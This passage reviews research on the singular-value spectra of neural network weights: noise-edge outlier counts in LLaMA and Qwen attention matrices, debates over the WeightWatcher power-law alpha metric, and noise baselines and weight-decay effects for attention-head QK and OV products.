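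| LLaMA-3-8B query | 4096 × 4096 | 1,535 (90.1%) | 1,290 (72%) | 1.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B key | 1024 × 4096 | 341 (75.4%) | 137 (25%) | 2.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B value | 1024 × 4096 | 219 (43.1%) | 137 (25%) | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B value | 256 × 1536 | 27 (18.2%) | 26 (17.6%) | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B value | 128 × 896 | 13 (15.6%) | 11 (15.2%) | 1.1 |

The two Qwen rows support the assumed formula because their counts and energy shares are both close to those of noise. This would be an unlikely coincidence if the study had used a different edge.

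Dewage and colleagues acknowledge that their variance estimate is approximate because the exact median differs slightly from their formula, and they say this could matter for matrices of unusual shape. But the error is largest for square matrices, where the estimate is about a third of the true variance. For a 1:4 matrix, the estimate is only about 27% too small.

A count at this threshold therefore mainly measures how steeply the upper part of the spectrum falls. The large counts are not evidence that more than a thousand directions per matrix exceed the noise. The matrices still differ from noise, since every reported count is above its noise value and the energy shares are also higher. Finding how many values exceed the true edge would require recounting from the spectra.

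Matrix shape also accounts for the study's most striking comparison, that value matrices have 6 to 27 times fewer outliers in models with grouped-query attention. Dewage and colleagues infer that the learned structure in these matrices is spread out instead of concentrated in a few directions, but grouped-query attention also makes value matrices smaller and less square. From LLaMA-2 to LLaMA-3, the outlier count falls from 1,392 to 219, a factor of 6.4. In noise matrices of the same shapes, it would fall even more, from about 1,290 to 137, a factor of 9.4, so LLaMA-3's value matrices have more outliers relative to noise than LLaMA-2's.

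In the two smaller Qwen models, the value matrices look like noise by this measure, but the key matrices do not. This could be an effect of grouped-query attention, but the study includes no Qwen model without it for comparison.

The claim that query matrices have the most outliers needs a similar correction. In LLaMA-2, query and key matrices have almost equal counts (1,519 and 1,517). In LLaMA-3, the query matrix has more outliers only because it has four times as many singular values, and the key matrix departs further from noise.

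Comparisons between matrices of the same shape remain valid, because the error in the threshold affects both equally. The upper part of the spectrum is steeper for query and key matrices than for value and output matrices in LLaMA-2, and steeper for keys than for values in LLaMA-3. The fall in energy shares from early to late layers is also measured across matrices of equal shape. These differences are consistent with those Staats and colleagues found using fitted noise curves.

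### Removing singular values above and below the threshold

Dewage and colleagues also removed parts of the spectra and measured how well the models then performed. They used three multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text; MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects; and PIQA, which tests physical common sense. Guessing gets about 25% of answers right on the first two and 50% on PIQA.

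In Mistral-7B, they set every outlier singular value in the query, key, value and output matrices to zero. In the LLaMA models, they instead removed randomly chosen singular values below the threshold, either as many as there were outliers or three quarters of that number. The second column gives the share of singular values they removed from the affected matrices.

| Model and part removed | Share removed | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
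|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all outliers | 34% | 81.4 → 25.6 | 62.7 → 26.9 | 82.3 → 50.8 |
| LLaMA-1-7B, below threshold | 27% | 76.1 → 75.4 | 35.2 → 29.2 | 79.3 → 79.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, below threshold | 27% | 76.0 → 73.7 | 45.8 → 35.8 | 79.0 → 77.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, below threshold | 36% | 76.0 → 71.0 | 45.8 → 32.9 | 79.0 → 75.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, output only, below threshold | 36% | 82.1 → 78.9 | 66.0 → 60.6 | 81.2 → 79.7 |
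| LLaMA-3-8B, value only, below threshold | 21% | 82.1 → 64.9 | 66.0 → 25.4 | 81.2 → 77.9 |

Removing the outliers, which were the largest third of Mistral's singular values, reduced the model to guessing. Those values are therefore indispensable, but the result does not show that the threshold separates signal from noise, because any cutoff that removed the same values would have had the same effect.

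The comparison with values below the threshold matches the number of singular values but not their energy. In LLaMA-2, the outliers hold on average 83% of a matrix's energy, while an equal number of random values below the threshold holds about 9%. No model received both treatments in full, so the comparison also mixes differences between models with differences between parts of the spectrum. A fairer test would remove equal amounts of energy from both parts of the spectrum in the same model.

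The results for values below the threshold are more informative, since they indicate that singular values inside the noise range can be essential to a model. Because the threshold is too low, everything below it is also below the true noise edge, as estimated from the median. Removing some of these values from LLaMA-2 lowered its MMLU score by 12.9 points, about 60% of its advantage over guessing. In LLaMA-3, removing about a fifth of the singular values from the value matrices alone, which held roughly 15% of those matrices' energy, reduced the MMLU score to chance level.

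Dewage and colleagues similarly conclude that the outliers are a dominant part of the learned structure, but not all of it. They note that they did not average over several random selections, so the exact size of the losses is uncertain. The collapse in LLaMA-3 comes from a single configuration, so that experiment would be worth repeating.

### Results that do not depend on the noise edge

Dewage and colleagues examine individual weights as well as singular values. They flag every entry larger than four standard deviations and find that these entries form horizontal bands in query matrices and vertical bands in output matrices. LLaMA-3's query matrices contain 883,337 such entries, compared with about 34,000 expected from Gaussian weights. The excess is real, but the bands still need to be compared with the shuffled and untrained controls that the paper recommends for future work.

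One table in the paper appears to count spectral outliers rather than the large entries it is supposed to total. Its figure for LLaMA-3's query matrices, 49,133, is almost exactly the number of spectral outliers per layer multiplied by 32 layers. The paper's claim that query and output matrices together hold about 85–93% of the large entries under grouped-query attention therefore restates the spectral counts, which depend on matrix shape.

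Setting the large entries to zero lowered LLaMA-3's MMLU score by 21.8 points for key matrices, 17.2 for query matrices and 4.8 for value matrices. Dewage and colleagues stress that removing far fewer entries from the key matrices did more damage, but key matrices are four times smaller than query matrices, and the share removed was similar, at 0.17% for keys and 0.16% for queries. Each key head also serves four query heads, so damage to one key head affects all four.

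The study's most robust structural finding is that certain dimensions of the residual stream stand out in layer after layer. Dewage and colleagues measured the length of every column of the query, key and value matrices and every row of the output matrices, then flagged those more than four standard deviations above the average. In LLaMA-2, dimension 2533 stands out in the query matrices of all 32 layers, and dimension 1512 in all 32 output matrices. If the lengths varied only by chance, this threshold would flag about one dimension per eight matrices, and hardly ever the same one twice.

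Some query and key columns may be large only because they compensate for a small layer normalisation gain on the same coordinate. Multiplying each column by its gain before measuring it would test this. This explanation does not apply to the rows of the output matrices, because those matrices write directly to the residual stream.

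## Fitting power laws to the largest singular values

In many large networks, the histogram of squared singular values falls off gradually at its upper end, so there is no clear noise edge from which to count outliers. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed describing the shape of this tail instead, by fitting a power law to the largest squared singular values. In this fit, the height of the histogram at a value λ is proportional to λ^(−alpha). A smaller alpha means a heavier tail, with more values far above the rest, and Martin and Mahoney claim that it also means a better-trained layer.

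They call the theory heavy-tailed self-regularization. Martin's program WeightWatcher computes alpha for each layer of a network from the layer's weights alone. If the theory is right, someone who downloads a model could judge its quality without training or test data. Other researchers already use alpha to set a separate learning rate for each layer and to decide how many of its weights to prune, as Hu and colleagues describe.

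### From a noise bulk to a heavy tail

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, sort spectra into five phases of training and a sixth, degenerate one.

| Phase | Spectrum |
|---|---|
| Random-like | Follows the Marchenko–Pastur law |
| Bleeding-out | A few values lie just above the noise edge |
| Bulk plus spikes | Outliers stand well clear of the bulk |
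| Bulk-decay | The upper end of the bulk runs into a tail |
| Heavy-tailed | No edge is visible, and a power law fits better than the noise curve |
| Rank-collapse | Many singular values are close to zero |

LeNet5, a digit-recognition network from 1998, reached only the bulk-plus-spikes phase. In its first fully connected layer, the bulk of squared singular values ends at about 3.5, and separate outliers extend to about 25. AlexNet and nearly every later network that Martin and Mahoney examined had heavy-tailed spectra. When they reduced the batch size for a miniature AlexNet from 500 to 2, its spectra changed from random-like to heavy-tailed, and its accuracy on new data rose. An extreme penalty on the size of the weights produced rank-collapse.

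Martin and Mahoney draw their explanation from physics. In a system whose parts are strongly correlated, fluctuations occur at every size, and no single scale separates signal from noise. They suppose that a network's weights become similarly correlated while absorbing correlations in the training data. These correlations can produce the tail even if no individual weight is unusually large. A shuffled baseline can distinguish a tail produced this way from one produced by large individual weights.

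Among 24 layers from image networks and 82 from language networks, more than 80% had an alpha between 2 and 4, and nearly all the others were below 6. The three fully connected layers of AlexNet had values of 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02. Proponents now treat 2 to 6 as the normal range for a well-trained layer, and they take lower values as a sign of overfitting and higher values as a sign of too little training.

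### How the fit works

The fit has to find both the exponent and the point where the tail starts:

1. Compute the singular values and square them.
2. Choose one squared value as a trial start, λ_min, and ignore everything below it.
3. Calculate the exponent that makes the n remaining values most likely: alpha = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min).
4. Measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. At each size λ, this compares the share of tail values below λ with the share that the fitted power law predicts, and takes the largest difference.
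5. Repeat for every possible start and keep the one with the smallest distance.

The formula in step 3 works because, under a power law, the logarithm of λ/λ_min averages 1/(alpha − 1). For example, if the tail starts at 2 and contains the values 4, 8 and 16, the logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, so alpha is 1 + 1/1.39 = 1.72.

Three values in the tail are far too few in practice. The standard error of the estimate is about (alpha − 1)/√n, so an alpha of 4 has a standard error of about 0.42 with 50 values in the tail and 0.95 with 10. The true uncertainty is larger because where the tail starts must also be estimated. Martin and Mahoney report that the method works reasonably well only for exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5, which excludes the upper half of the range from 2 to 6.

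Hu and colleagues instead use the Hill estimator, which applies the same formula to a chosen number of the largest values, without the search in steps 4 and 5.

### What alpha means for a scree plot

If the histogram falls as λ^(−alpha), the number of values above λ falls as λ^(−(alpha − 1)). Since the k-th largest value has k − 1 values above it, it must be roughly proportional to k^(−1/(alpha − 1)). Taking the square root gives the singular values themselves:

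σₖ ∝ k^(−1/(2(alpha − 1))).

A power law appears as a straight line on a log-log scree plot. The table below shows the formula's results for a matrix whose 1000 singular values all follow the power law, although real fits usually cover only the largest singular values. The last row is for a 1000 × 1000 noise matrix.

| Alpha | Fall in σ from rank 1 to rank 1000 | Stable rank | Components for 90% of the energy |
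|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32-fold | 7.5 | 473 |
| 4 | 3.2-fold | 149 | 855 |
| 6 | 2-fold | 313 | 877 |
| Noise | usually over 1000-fold | 250 | about 510 |

A heavy-tailed spectrum therefore need not be low-rank. At an alpha of 2, the top directions are strong enough to bring the stable rank down to 7.5, but an approximation that keeps 90% of the energy still needs almost half of the components. At an alpha of 4, a typical value for a trained layer, keeping 90% of the energy takes more components than it does for noise.

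Papers also define the exponent in different ways, so a tail reported only as having exponent 3 could belong to several quite different spectra. If the histogram of squared singular values has a tail with an alpha of 4, the number of squared values above a threshold falls off with an exponent of 3. For singular values that have not been squared, the exponents are 7 for the histogram and 6 for the count. Martin and Mahoney also use a separate exponent μ for random matrices with heavy-tailed entries, where alpha = 1 + μ/2 if the tail is heavy enough.

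### Alpha for pure noise

The spectrum of a Gaussian noise matrix has an edge and no power-law tail, but the formula still returns a number. The values below follow from the Marchenko–Pastur law and depend on how much of the spectrum counts as the tail.

| Share of singular values in the tail | Alpha, square noise | Alpha, 1:4 noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 10.6 |
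| 5% | 10.3 | 17.0 |

A Hill estimate from the upper half of the spectrum would give a square noise matrix an exponent near 2, the value that proponents associate with the best layers. The range from 2 to 6 is therefore meaningful only for a particular way of choosing where the tail starts.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, measured the noise baseline for WeightWatcher, which searches for the start. They generated 10,000 untrained 512 × 512 layers. The median alpha was 9.0, but individual values ran from 3.5 to 57, and 17% were between 2 and 6. For 768 × 768 layers, the median was 10.6 and 8% were in the range. (Their paper prints the formula for alpha without the leading 1, but the measured values come from WeightWatcher.)

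So one layer with an alpha of 5 is weak evidence of training. If all six layers of a network have alphas between 2 and 6, the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Alpha can be used to distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, but ranking trained networks by quality is harder.

### Evidence from pretrained models

*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) compared spectral metrics with the published accuracies of image classifiers. Its main metric was weighted alpha, which multiplies each layer's alpha by the logarithm of its largest squared singular value and averages the result over layers. A simpler metric, the log spectral norm, averages those logarithms without multiplying by alpha. The table shows R², the share of the variation in test error that each metric explains within a series of related models.

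| Series | Models | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Including alpha clearly helped in the largest series, but it made little difference or was slightly worse in VGG and DenseNet. A high R² is also easy to get with four to six models that differ mainly in depth, because any number that changes steadily with depth will correlate with accuracy. These results do not directly support plain alpha, which Martin and colleagues say ranks models in such series less well.

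They recommend plain alpha for finding poorly trained models. Their main example compares GPT with GPT2-small, which has the same architecture but was trained on more and better data. Some layers of GPT have an alpha as high as 12, while every layer of GPT2-small is at 6 or below. Weighted alpha wrongly ranks GPT as better, at 7.0 against 9.6 for GPT2-small, because many of GPT's layers have unusually small largest singular values. The difference in plain alpha is large, but it comes from one pair of models. Among the larger GPT-2 models, average alpha hardly changes with size, at 3.82 for medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for XL.

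Martin and colleagues also summarise regressions on 108 of the more than 400 models they collected. They include only architectures that have at least five models and whose metrics correlated positively with test error. This excludes cases where the metrics failed, so the averages cannot show how often the metrics work. The summary table also gives mean R² values of about 3.9, which must be a mistake because R² cannot exceed 1.

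Yang, Theisen and colleagues, including Martin and Mahoney, ran a broader study of language models in *Test Accuracy vs. Generalization Gap* (2023). They compared 28 metrics on hundreds of transformers that they trained with different amounts of data, model sizes and settings, and on 51 pretrained models from eight families. Metrics based on heavy tails correlated more strongly with test performance than the more popular alternatives did. This is the best evidence that the tail's shape carries information about quality in language models, but it is correlational.

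### A Simpson's paradox

The proponents themselves found that pooling different networks can hide or reverse the relationship. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021), Martin and Mahoney analysed networks from a public contest on predicting how well models do on new data. Metrics based on the shape of the tail, such as alpha, worked well among networks of the same depth but could fail when they pooled networks of different depths. Metrics based on the size of the weights showed the opposite pattern.

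This is a Simpson's paradox, a trend that holds within every group but disappears or reverses in the combined data. Some invented numbers show how it can happen:

| Network | Alpha | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow A | 3.0 | 80% |
| Shallow B | 3.5 | 78% |
| Deep A | 4.0 | 90% |
| Deep B | 4.5 | 88% |

At each depth, the network with the smaller alpha is more accurate. But across all four networks, the more accurate ones have larger alphas, because depth raises both accuracy and alpha.

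Alpha is therefore more useful for comparing training runs of one architecture than for choosing between architectures. Martin and colleagues give a similar warning. Their plots show alpha staying near 2 through most layers of a deep ResNet but reaching about 8 in some layers of a DenseNet. They suggest that DenseNets have too many connections and leave many layers poorly optimised, but the plots would look the same if alpha normally differed between the two architectures.

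### Whether the tail is a power law

If a tail follows a power law, the Hill estimator gives roughly the same exponent however many of the largest values one includes. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow applied this test to trained image networks in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) and concluded that a single exponent cannot, in general, describe the tails.

Martin and Mahoney had allowed for part of this. They claimed a power law only over a limited range of values and showed that finite matrix size distorts the fitted exponent. Martin and colleagues add that when alpha is large, its exact value is unreliable, but one can still trust that it is large. This is a reasonable defence of alpha as a rough measure of how steeply the tail falls, but a weaker one of the physical theory, in which the exponent itself has a meaning.

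Mason-Williams and colleagues tested the shape of the tails differently. For each layer of five pretrained models, they compared the power law with four other distributions and checked which made the observed tail significantly more likely. The models were ResNet34, a vision transformer (ViT), GPT2, GPT2-Large and Pythia-1B. The table totals their counts over all 345 layers.

| Alternative | Power law better | Alternative better | Undecided |
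|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 34 | 9 | 302 |
| Log-normal | 0 | 20 | 325 |
| Stretched exponential | 3 | 23 | 319 |
| Truncated power law | 0 | 50 | 295 |

(One entry in the paper's ResNet34 results reads 17, but its percentage and the number of layers imply 14, which the total here uses.)

In most layers, the data cannot rule out an exponential, which is not heavy-tailed. The results therefore do not refute the power law, but they give little reason to prefer it. A truncated power law follows a power law up to some size and then falls faster. It includes the plain power law as a special case, so it can never fit worse. Its 50 wins are compatible with the theory, since Martin and Mahoney also found that it described several layers best. However, they found no layer that a log-normal or an exponential described better among the image-network layers for which they list results.

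The evidence against a plain power law is stronger for a small network trained on MNIST. Mason-Williams and colleagues pooled the spectra of 100 trained copies of the network, which gave 51,200 values for each of the first five layers. In every layer, the log-normal, stretched exponential and truncated power law all fitted significantly better than the power law. However, with so many values, even a slight departure from a power law becomes statistically significant, and pooling 100 power laws with different exponents would not produce a power law.

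### Correcting for matrix shape

Alpha also depends on matrix shape, as the noise table above shows. A program that gives higher learning rates to layers with a high alpha would therefore assign different rates to a square noise matrix and a 1:4 noise matrix, even though neither contains learned structure.

Hu and colleagues remove much of this bias with their equally shaped blocks. They tested the correction on AlphaPruning, a method that uses alpha to decide how many weights to remove from each layer of a language model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With 80% of the weights removed from LLaMA-7B, the correction reduced perplexity from 96.0 to 79.4. With 70% removed from LLaMA-13B by a cruder method, perplexity fell from 2029 to 414.

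These improvements suggest that the shape bias was harmful. They are less impressive in practice because pruning badly damaged all of these models. For comparison, Mason-Williams and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 19 on similar text for GPT2-Large, a much smaller model.

Cutting a matrix into blocks can also hide weak signals. Suppose a signal is spread evenly over a square matrix, and the blocks are half as wide and half as high. The signal in each block is half as strong, but the noise edge falls only to 71% of its original value. A signal 1.3 times as strong as needed to produce an outlier in the full matrix would be only 0.92 times as strong as needed in a block, so it would produce no outlier there. The corrected alpha therefore describes the blocks and may miss structure visible only in the whole matrix.

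### Rescaling and replacing layers

Mason-Williams and colleagues also examined how much spectral metrics can change when a network's behaviour does not. Their exact result concerns two layers with a ReLU between them, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying the first weight matrix by a positive number b and dividing the second by b leaves the network's output unchanged, because a ReLU scales its output along with its input. The squared singular values of the first matrix grow by a factor of b², and those of the second shrink by the same factor. (Similar rescalings are possible between the weights inside an attention head.)

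| Metric | Change in the first layer | Change in the average over both layers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest squared singular value | multiplied by b² | can be as large as one likes |
| Logarithm of that value | + 2 log b | none |
| Weighted alpha | + 2 · alpha₁ · log b | (alpha₁ − alpha₂) · log b |
| Alpha, stable rank | none | none |

If the two layers have alphas of 3 and 5 and b is 10, average weighted alpha, computed with base-10 logarithms, falls by 2, which is nearly as large as the difference between GPT and GPT2-small. Mason-Williams and colleagues are therefore right that rescaling can make weighted alpha arbitrary. They are wrong that averaging over layers helps none of the metrics, because the changes in the two layers cancel exactly for the log spectral norm and the logarithm of the energy. Martin and colleagues use these two metrics in this averaged form.

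Plain alpha does not change under rescaling, so the case against it relies on experiments that replace whole layers. Re-initialising a layer restores the weights it had before training, and re-randomising it draws new weights from the same distribution as those initial weights. Replacing some layers in these ways harms the network's performance surprisingly little.

Mason-Williams and colleagues first tried this on the 100 copies of the MNIST network, which have an average accuracy of 96.8% and average alphas between 3.8 and 4.8 in their six layers. Re-initialising the third, fourth or fifth layer lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points, although it often raised alpha far above 6. Re-randomising any layer lowered accuracy to chance, but some of the random layers had an alpha of about 5.

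Neither alpha nor any other number computed from singular values could distinguish re-initialised layers from re-randomised ones, because both come from the same random distribution and so have statistically identical spectra. The re-initialised layer works better because the other layers adapted to its particular starting weights during training. This adaptation depends on the directions of the singular vectors, which the singular values do not capture.

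The paper also reports near-zero correlations between alpha and accuracy after replacement. These are weak evidence for or against the theory, because all the replaced layers are untrained and differences in alpha among them mostly reflect chance in the fit.

Results for larger models are more informative. Each row of the table gives averages over many trials, with one layer replaced at a time. The original alpha is the average over the whole model.

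| Model and replaced layer | Accuracy | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large, query-key-value | 43.9% → 43.6% | 4.0 → 22.9 |
| ViT, query-key-value | 79.1% → 77.8% | 4.3 → 18.0 |
| Pythia-1B, query-key-value | 47.7% → 42.2% | 4.8 → 29.2 |
| Pythia-1B, MLP up-projection | 47.7% → 33.3% | 4.8 → 25.3 |
| ResNet34, first convolution in a block | 73.3% → 2.5% | 3.4 → 22.6 |

(The Pythia layers went back to their initial weights, and the others received new random ones.)

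Replacing a layer raised alpha to around 20 or more in every row, whether the network lost 0.3 points of accuracy or 71. The increase indicated that the layer was untrained, but not how much the network depended on it. This matters when using alpha to find layers that a network can do without.

A proponent could reply that the theory does not cover how much a network depends on a layer. It associates a large alpha with too little training, which is correct for a random matrix. Replacing one layer also has little effect on a large network's average alpha. In GPT2-Large, which has 145 layers, the average would rise by only 0.13, alongside a loss of 0.3 points. But average alpha differs by only 0.16 between GPT2-Large and GPT2-XL, so differences that small cannot be used to rank models.

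### Whether good networks need a heavy tail

Mason-Williams and colleagues tested on MNIST whether good performance requires an alpha between 2 and 6. They fixed every layer's singular values before training and let only the singular vectors change. They trained ten networks each with alphas of 2–6, 10–12 and 18–20, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy. The group with the highest alphas reached 90.2%, compared with 96.8% for ordinary training. Fixing the spectrum therefore lowered accuracy, but the drop was not meaningfully smaller for networks with heavier tails (lower alphas).

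In another experiment, they set all singular values to 1 at the start and then trained different parts of the decomposition.

| Part that could change | Test accuracy | Final average alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values only | 37.2% | 10 |
| Singular vectors only | 95.5% | about 100,000 |
| Both | 97.5% | 34 |

Training only the singular vectors worked almost as well as training everything, while training only the singular values worked much worse. Alpha is huge in the second row because all the values are nearly equal. The best networks in this experiment still had an average alpha far above 6.

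The starting spectrum also influenced the final one. Networks with standard initial weights ended with an average alpha between 2 and 6, while many that started with flatter spectra ended above 6 and still learned the task. Networks whose initial alpha was between 1 and 3 started with too heavy a tail and failed to learn. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that the usual range results partly from common ways of initialising and training networks.

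These experiments show that a small network can perform well on MNIST without a heavy tail. They do not settle whether alpha predicts quality among large networks trained in the usual way, since alpha could predict quality without causing it. MNIST is also an easy task, and Martin and Mahoney never claimed that small networks such as LeNet5 develop heavy tails. Repeating the fixed-spectrum experiment on a language model would be a much stronger test.

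### The proponents' current theory

*SETOL*, a theory that Martin published with Christopher Hinrichs in 2025, tries to explain why alpha should matter. It starts from a classic model in statistical mechanics, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network, and replaces the model's weight vectors with matrices. It then derives a formula for how much each layer contributes to performance on new data. Martin and Hinrichs call the theory semi-empirical because the formula takes the layer's measured spectrum as input.

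In this theory, learning is ideal when alpha equals 2, which is also the boundary between generalising and overfitting. The derivation also gives a second condition for ideal learning, based on renormalisation, a physics technique that replaces a complicated system with a simpler one while keeping its strongest correlations. The paper tests its assumptions on a three-layer network and reports that the second condition and alpha agree closely, both in that network and in large pretrained models.

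This agreement suggests the theory is internally consistent, but it is weak evidence that either number measures quality, because both come from the same spectrum. Any defense of the theory also has to explain the MNIST networks that reached 97.5% accuracy with an average alpha of 34, though they do not contradict it outright, since networks with an alpha of 2 might have done better. The prediction would be easier to test with many large models that share an architecture and training data but differ in alpha, by checking whether accuracy on new data peaks at an alpha near 2.

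## Spectra of attention heads: the OV and QK matrices

Power-law fits and noise edges usually describe a single weight matrix, but an attention head acts only through two products of its weights, the OV and QK matrices. A product of two random matrices has a wider spectrum than a single random matrix, so these products need their own noise baseline.

### Why analysts read the products

Let W_Q and W_K be a head's query and key matrices, each with 64 rows and 768 columns. Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix R, replace W_Q with R W_Q, and replace W_K with (R⁻¹)ᵀW_K. The two changes cancel in the product W_QᵀW_K, so every attention score stays the same. The singular values of the separate matrices, however, can change almost at will. Here are three versions of the same head, simplified to two inner dimensions:

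| Query matrix | Key matrix | QK matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 2.45, 1.41 | 2.45, 1.41 | 6, 2 |
| 1, 1 | 6, 2 | 6, 2 |
| 6, 0.1 | 1, 20 | 6, 2 |

In the last version, the key matrix stretches one direction 20 times as much as the other, but that direction is the weaker one in the QK matrix. The value and output matrices can likewise change without changing the OV matrix.

The head dimension caps the rank of both products at 64, so a rank of 64 out of 768 is expected, and an effective rank should be compared with 64. Because most of the 768 singular values are zero, their median is also zero, and an automatic method that estimates noise from the median would classify every nonzero value as signal.

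Analysts can avoid computing the zero singular values by first taking the reduced SVD of each factor. If the factors are A = U₁S₁V₁ᵀ and B = U₂S₂V₂ᵀ, the nonzero singular values of AB are those of the 64 × 64 matrix S₁V₁ᵀU₂S₂.

### The spectrum of an untrained head

Suppose the entries of both factors are independent random numbers with mean zero. Let c be the head dimension divided by the width of the residual stream, and let x be a squared singular value of the product divided by the average of the nonzero ones. The range of x follows in four steps:

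1. The nonzero squared singular values of W_QᵀW_K are the eigenvalues of the 64 × 64 matrix (W_K W_Kᵀ)(W_Q W_Qᵀ).
2. Each bracket follows the Marchenko–Pastur law with ratio c.
3. Free probability, a theory of large random matrices, assigns each spectrum a function called its S-transform. Multiplying two independent matrices multiplies their S-transforms. Each bracket has the S-transform 1/(1 + cz), so the product has 1/(1 + cz)².
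4. Converting this back into a spectrum gives x = (1 + z)(1 + cz)²/z. The edges are the turning points of this expression, where 2cz² + cz − 1 = 0.

For GPT-2 small, which has a 768-dimensional stream and 64-dimensional heads, c is 1/12. The equation's solutions are z = 2.21 and z = −2.71, which put the edges of x at 2.04 and 0.38.

| Model | c | Range of x, one matrix | Range of x, product | Largest / smallest singular value, product | Participation ratio / head dimension, product |
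|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1/8 | 0.42–1.83 | 0.29–2.33 | 2.9 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 small | 1/12 | 0.51–1.66 | 0.38–2.04 | 2.3 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1/16 | 0.56–1.56 | 0.44–1.87 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1/32 | 0.68–1.38 | 0.58–1.58 | 1.7 | 0.94 |

The product has a wider spectrum because both factors stretch the head's inner directions unevenly. In GPT-2 small, each random factor stretches its strongest direction 1.8 times as much as its weakest. If the two factors had the same strongest and weakest directions, the product's largest singular value would be 3.3 times its smallest. Random directions rarely line up that well, so the actual ratio is 2.3. The participation ratio, as a share of the head dimension, is 1/(1 + 2c) for the product and 1/(1 + c) for one factor.

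Applying the single-matrix edge of 1.66 to an untrained GPT-2 head would falsely mark about five of its 64 nonzero singular values as outliers, and these would hold 15% of the energy. Shuffling the entries of the product is worse, because it spreads the energy over 768 singular values instead of 64. This puts the noise edge at x = 0.33, below the smallest nonzero value of an untrained head, so all 64 values would count as outliers. A shuffled baseline for a head should permute the entries of each factor separately and then multiply the factors.

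### What trained heads look like

*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post its author marks as unfinished, simulates this baseline for GPT-2 small and compares it with the trained QK matrices. The simulated spectrum is somewhat wider than the single-matrix law, as the calculation above predicts.

Most of the trained heads have participation ratios near the random prediction, and their largest squared singular value is typically about four times the smallest. Noise would make it about five times the smallest for a head of this size, so training has not spread these spectra out. The clearest exceptions are in the earliest layers, where some heads have one or two values far above the rest. Heads within one layer also differ a lot.

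Larger models have lower participation ratios, especially in the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Noise would produce the opposite trend, because heads become narrower relative to the stream as these models grow. The expected share for noise rises from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.95 in the largest. OV matrices can also differ greatly from noise. In the disputed GPT-2-medium plot, the nonzero singular values span a factor of about 17, compared with 2.1 for noise.

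The post's details need checking, since its text and caption disagree about which of two example heads has the outliers, and it mentions layer 18 of a 12-layer model. The spectra also don't support its suggestion that GPT-2's attention may be hard to interpret because most heads have no dominant direction. A head that attends to earlier copies of the current token would ideally treat all 64 directions equally, since any of them may help to tell tokens apart, so its spectrum would be flat even though its function is easy to describe.

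A separate forum analysis sorted the heads of Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 models into six groups by the shape of their QK spectra. The average histogram of squared singular values in each group fits a gamma distribution, a curve with one peak and a longer right tail. Pure noise also has a spectrum of roughly this shape, so a good fit is not evidence of learning.

The fitted shape parameter k is more useful. It corresponds to a participation ratio of k/(k + 1) times the head dimension. Noise gives k = 1/(2c), which for heads of dimension 128 is 4 in a 1024-dimensional model and 20 in a 5120-dimensional one. A group with k = 4 would therefore look like noise in the smaller model but much more concentrated than noise in the larger one.

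The analysis has no such baseline, and the clustering method returns six groups whether or not six types of head exist. Its comparisons between layers are more robust because all heads in a model have the same shape. In three versions of Mistral-7B, for instance, the spread of the squared singular values declines almost steadily with depth. The analysis has not yet tested whether heads with similar spectra do similar things.

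### How weight decay lowers the rank of a head

Some heads have a low effective rank, and weight decay is one cause. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, explain why weight decay affects a product of matrices differently from a single matrix. To give the QK matrix a direction of strength s, the head needs a query direction of strength a and a key direction of strength b with ab = s. Weight decay penalises (a² + b²)/2. For a given s, this penalty is smallest when a = b = √s, where it equals s. For the whole head, the minimum penalty is the sum of the QK matrix's singular values, called the nuclear norm.

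For a single matrix, the weight decay penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared singular values. It pushes a singular value down less as the value shrinks, so the value never reaches zero. The nuclear norm pushes small and large values down equally and can reduce the small ones to zero. Kobayashi et al. work this out for a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs. The numbers below come from applying their formulas to five directions with a decay strength of 0.4.

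| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without decay | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Decay on one matrix | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Decay on two factors | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

They also prove that, if the weights stay bounded, the penalty on the factors approaches the nuclear norm exponentially fast in an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps. The effect can therefore appear before the loss stops falling.

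By then the factors are balanced, meaning that each factor's singular values are the square roots of the product's. This removes the ambiguity in the factors' spectra. In LLaMA-2-7B, the matching rows of the query and key matrices have nearly equal lengths, and the two penalties almost coincide for every head. In a balanced model, the spectrum of one head's key matrix carries information, although it is flatter than the product's. If two singular values of the key matrix differ by a factor of 2, the corresponding values of the QK matrix differ by a factor of 4.

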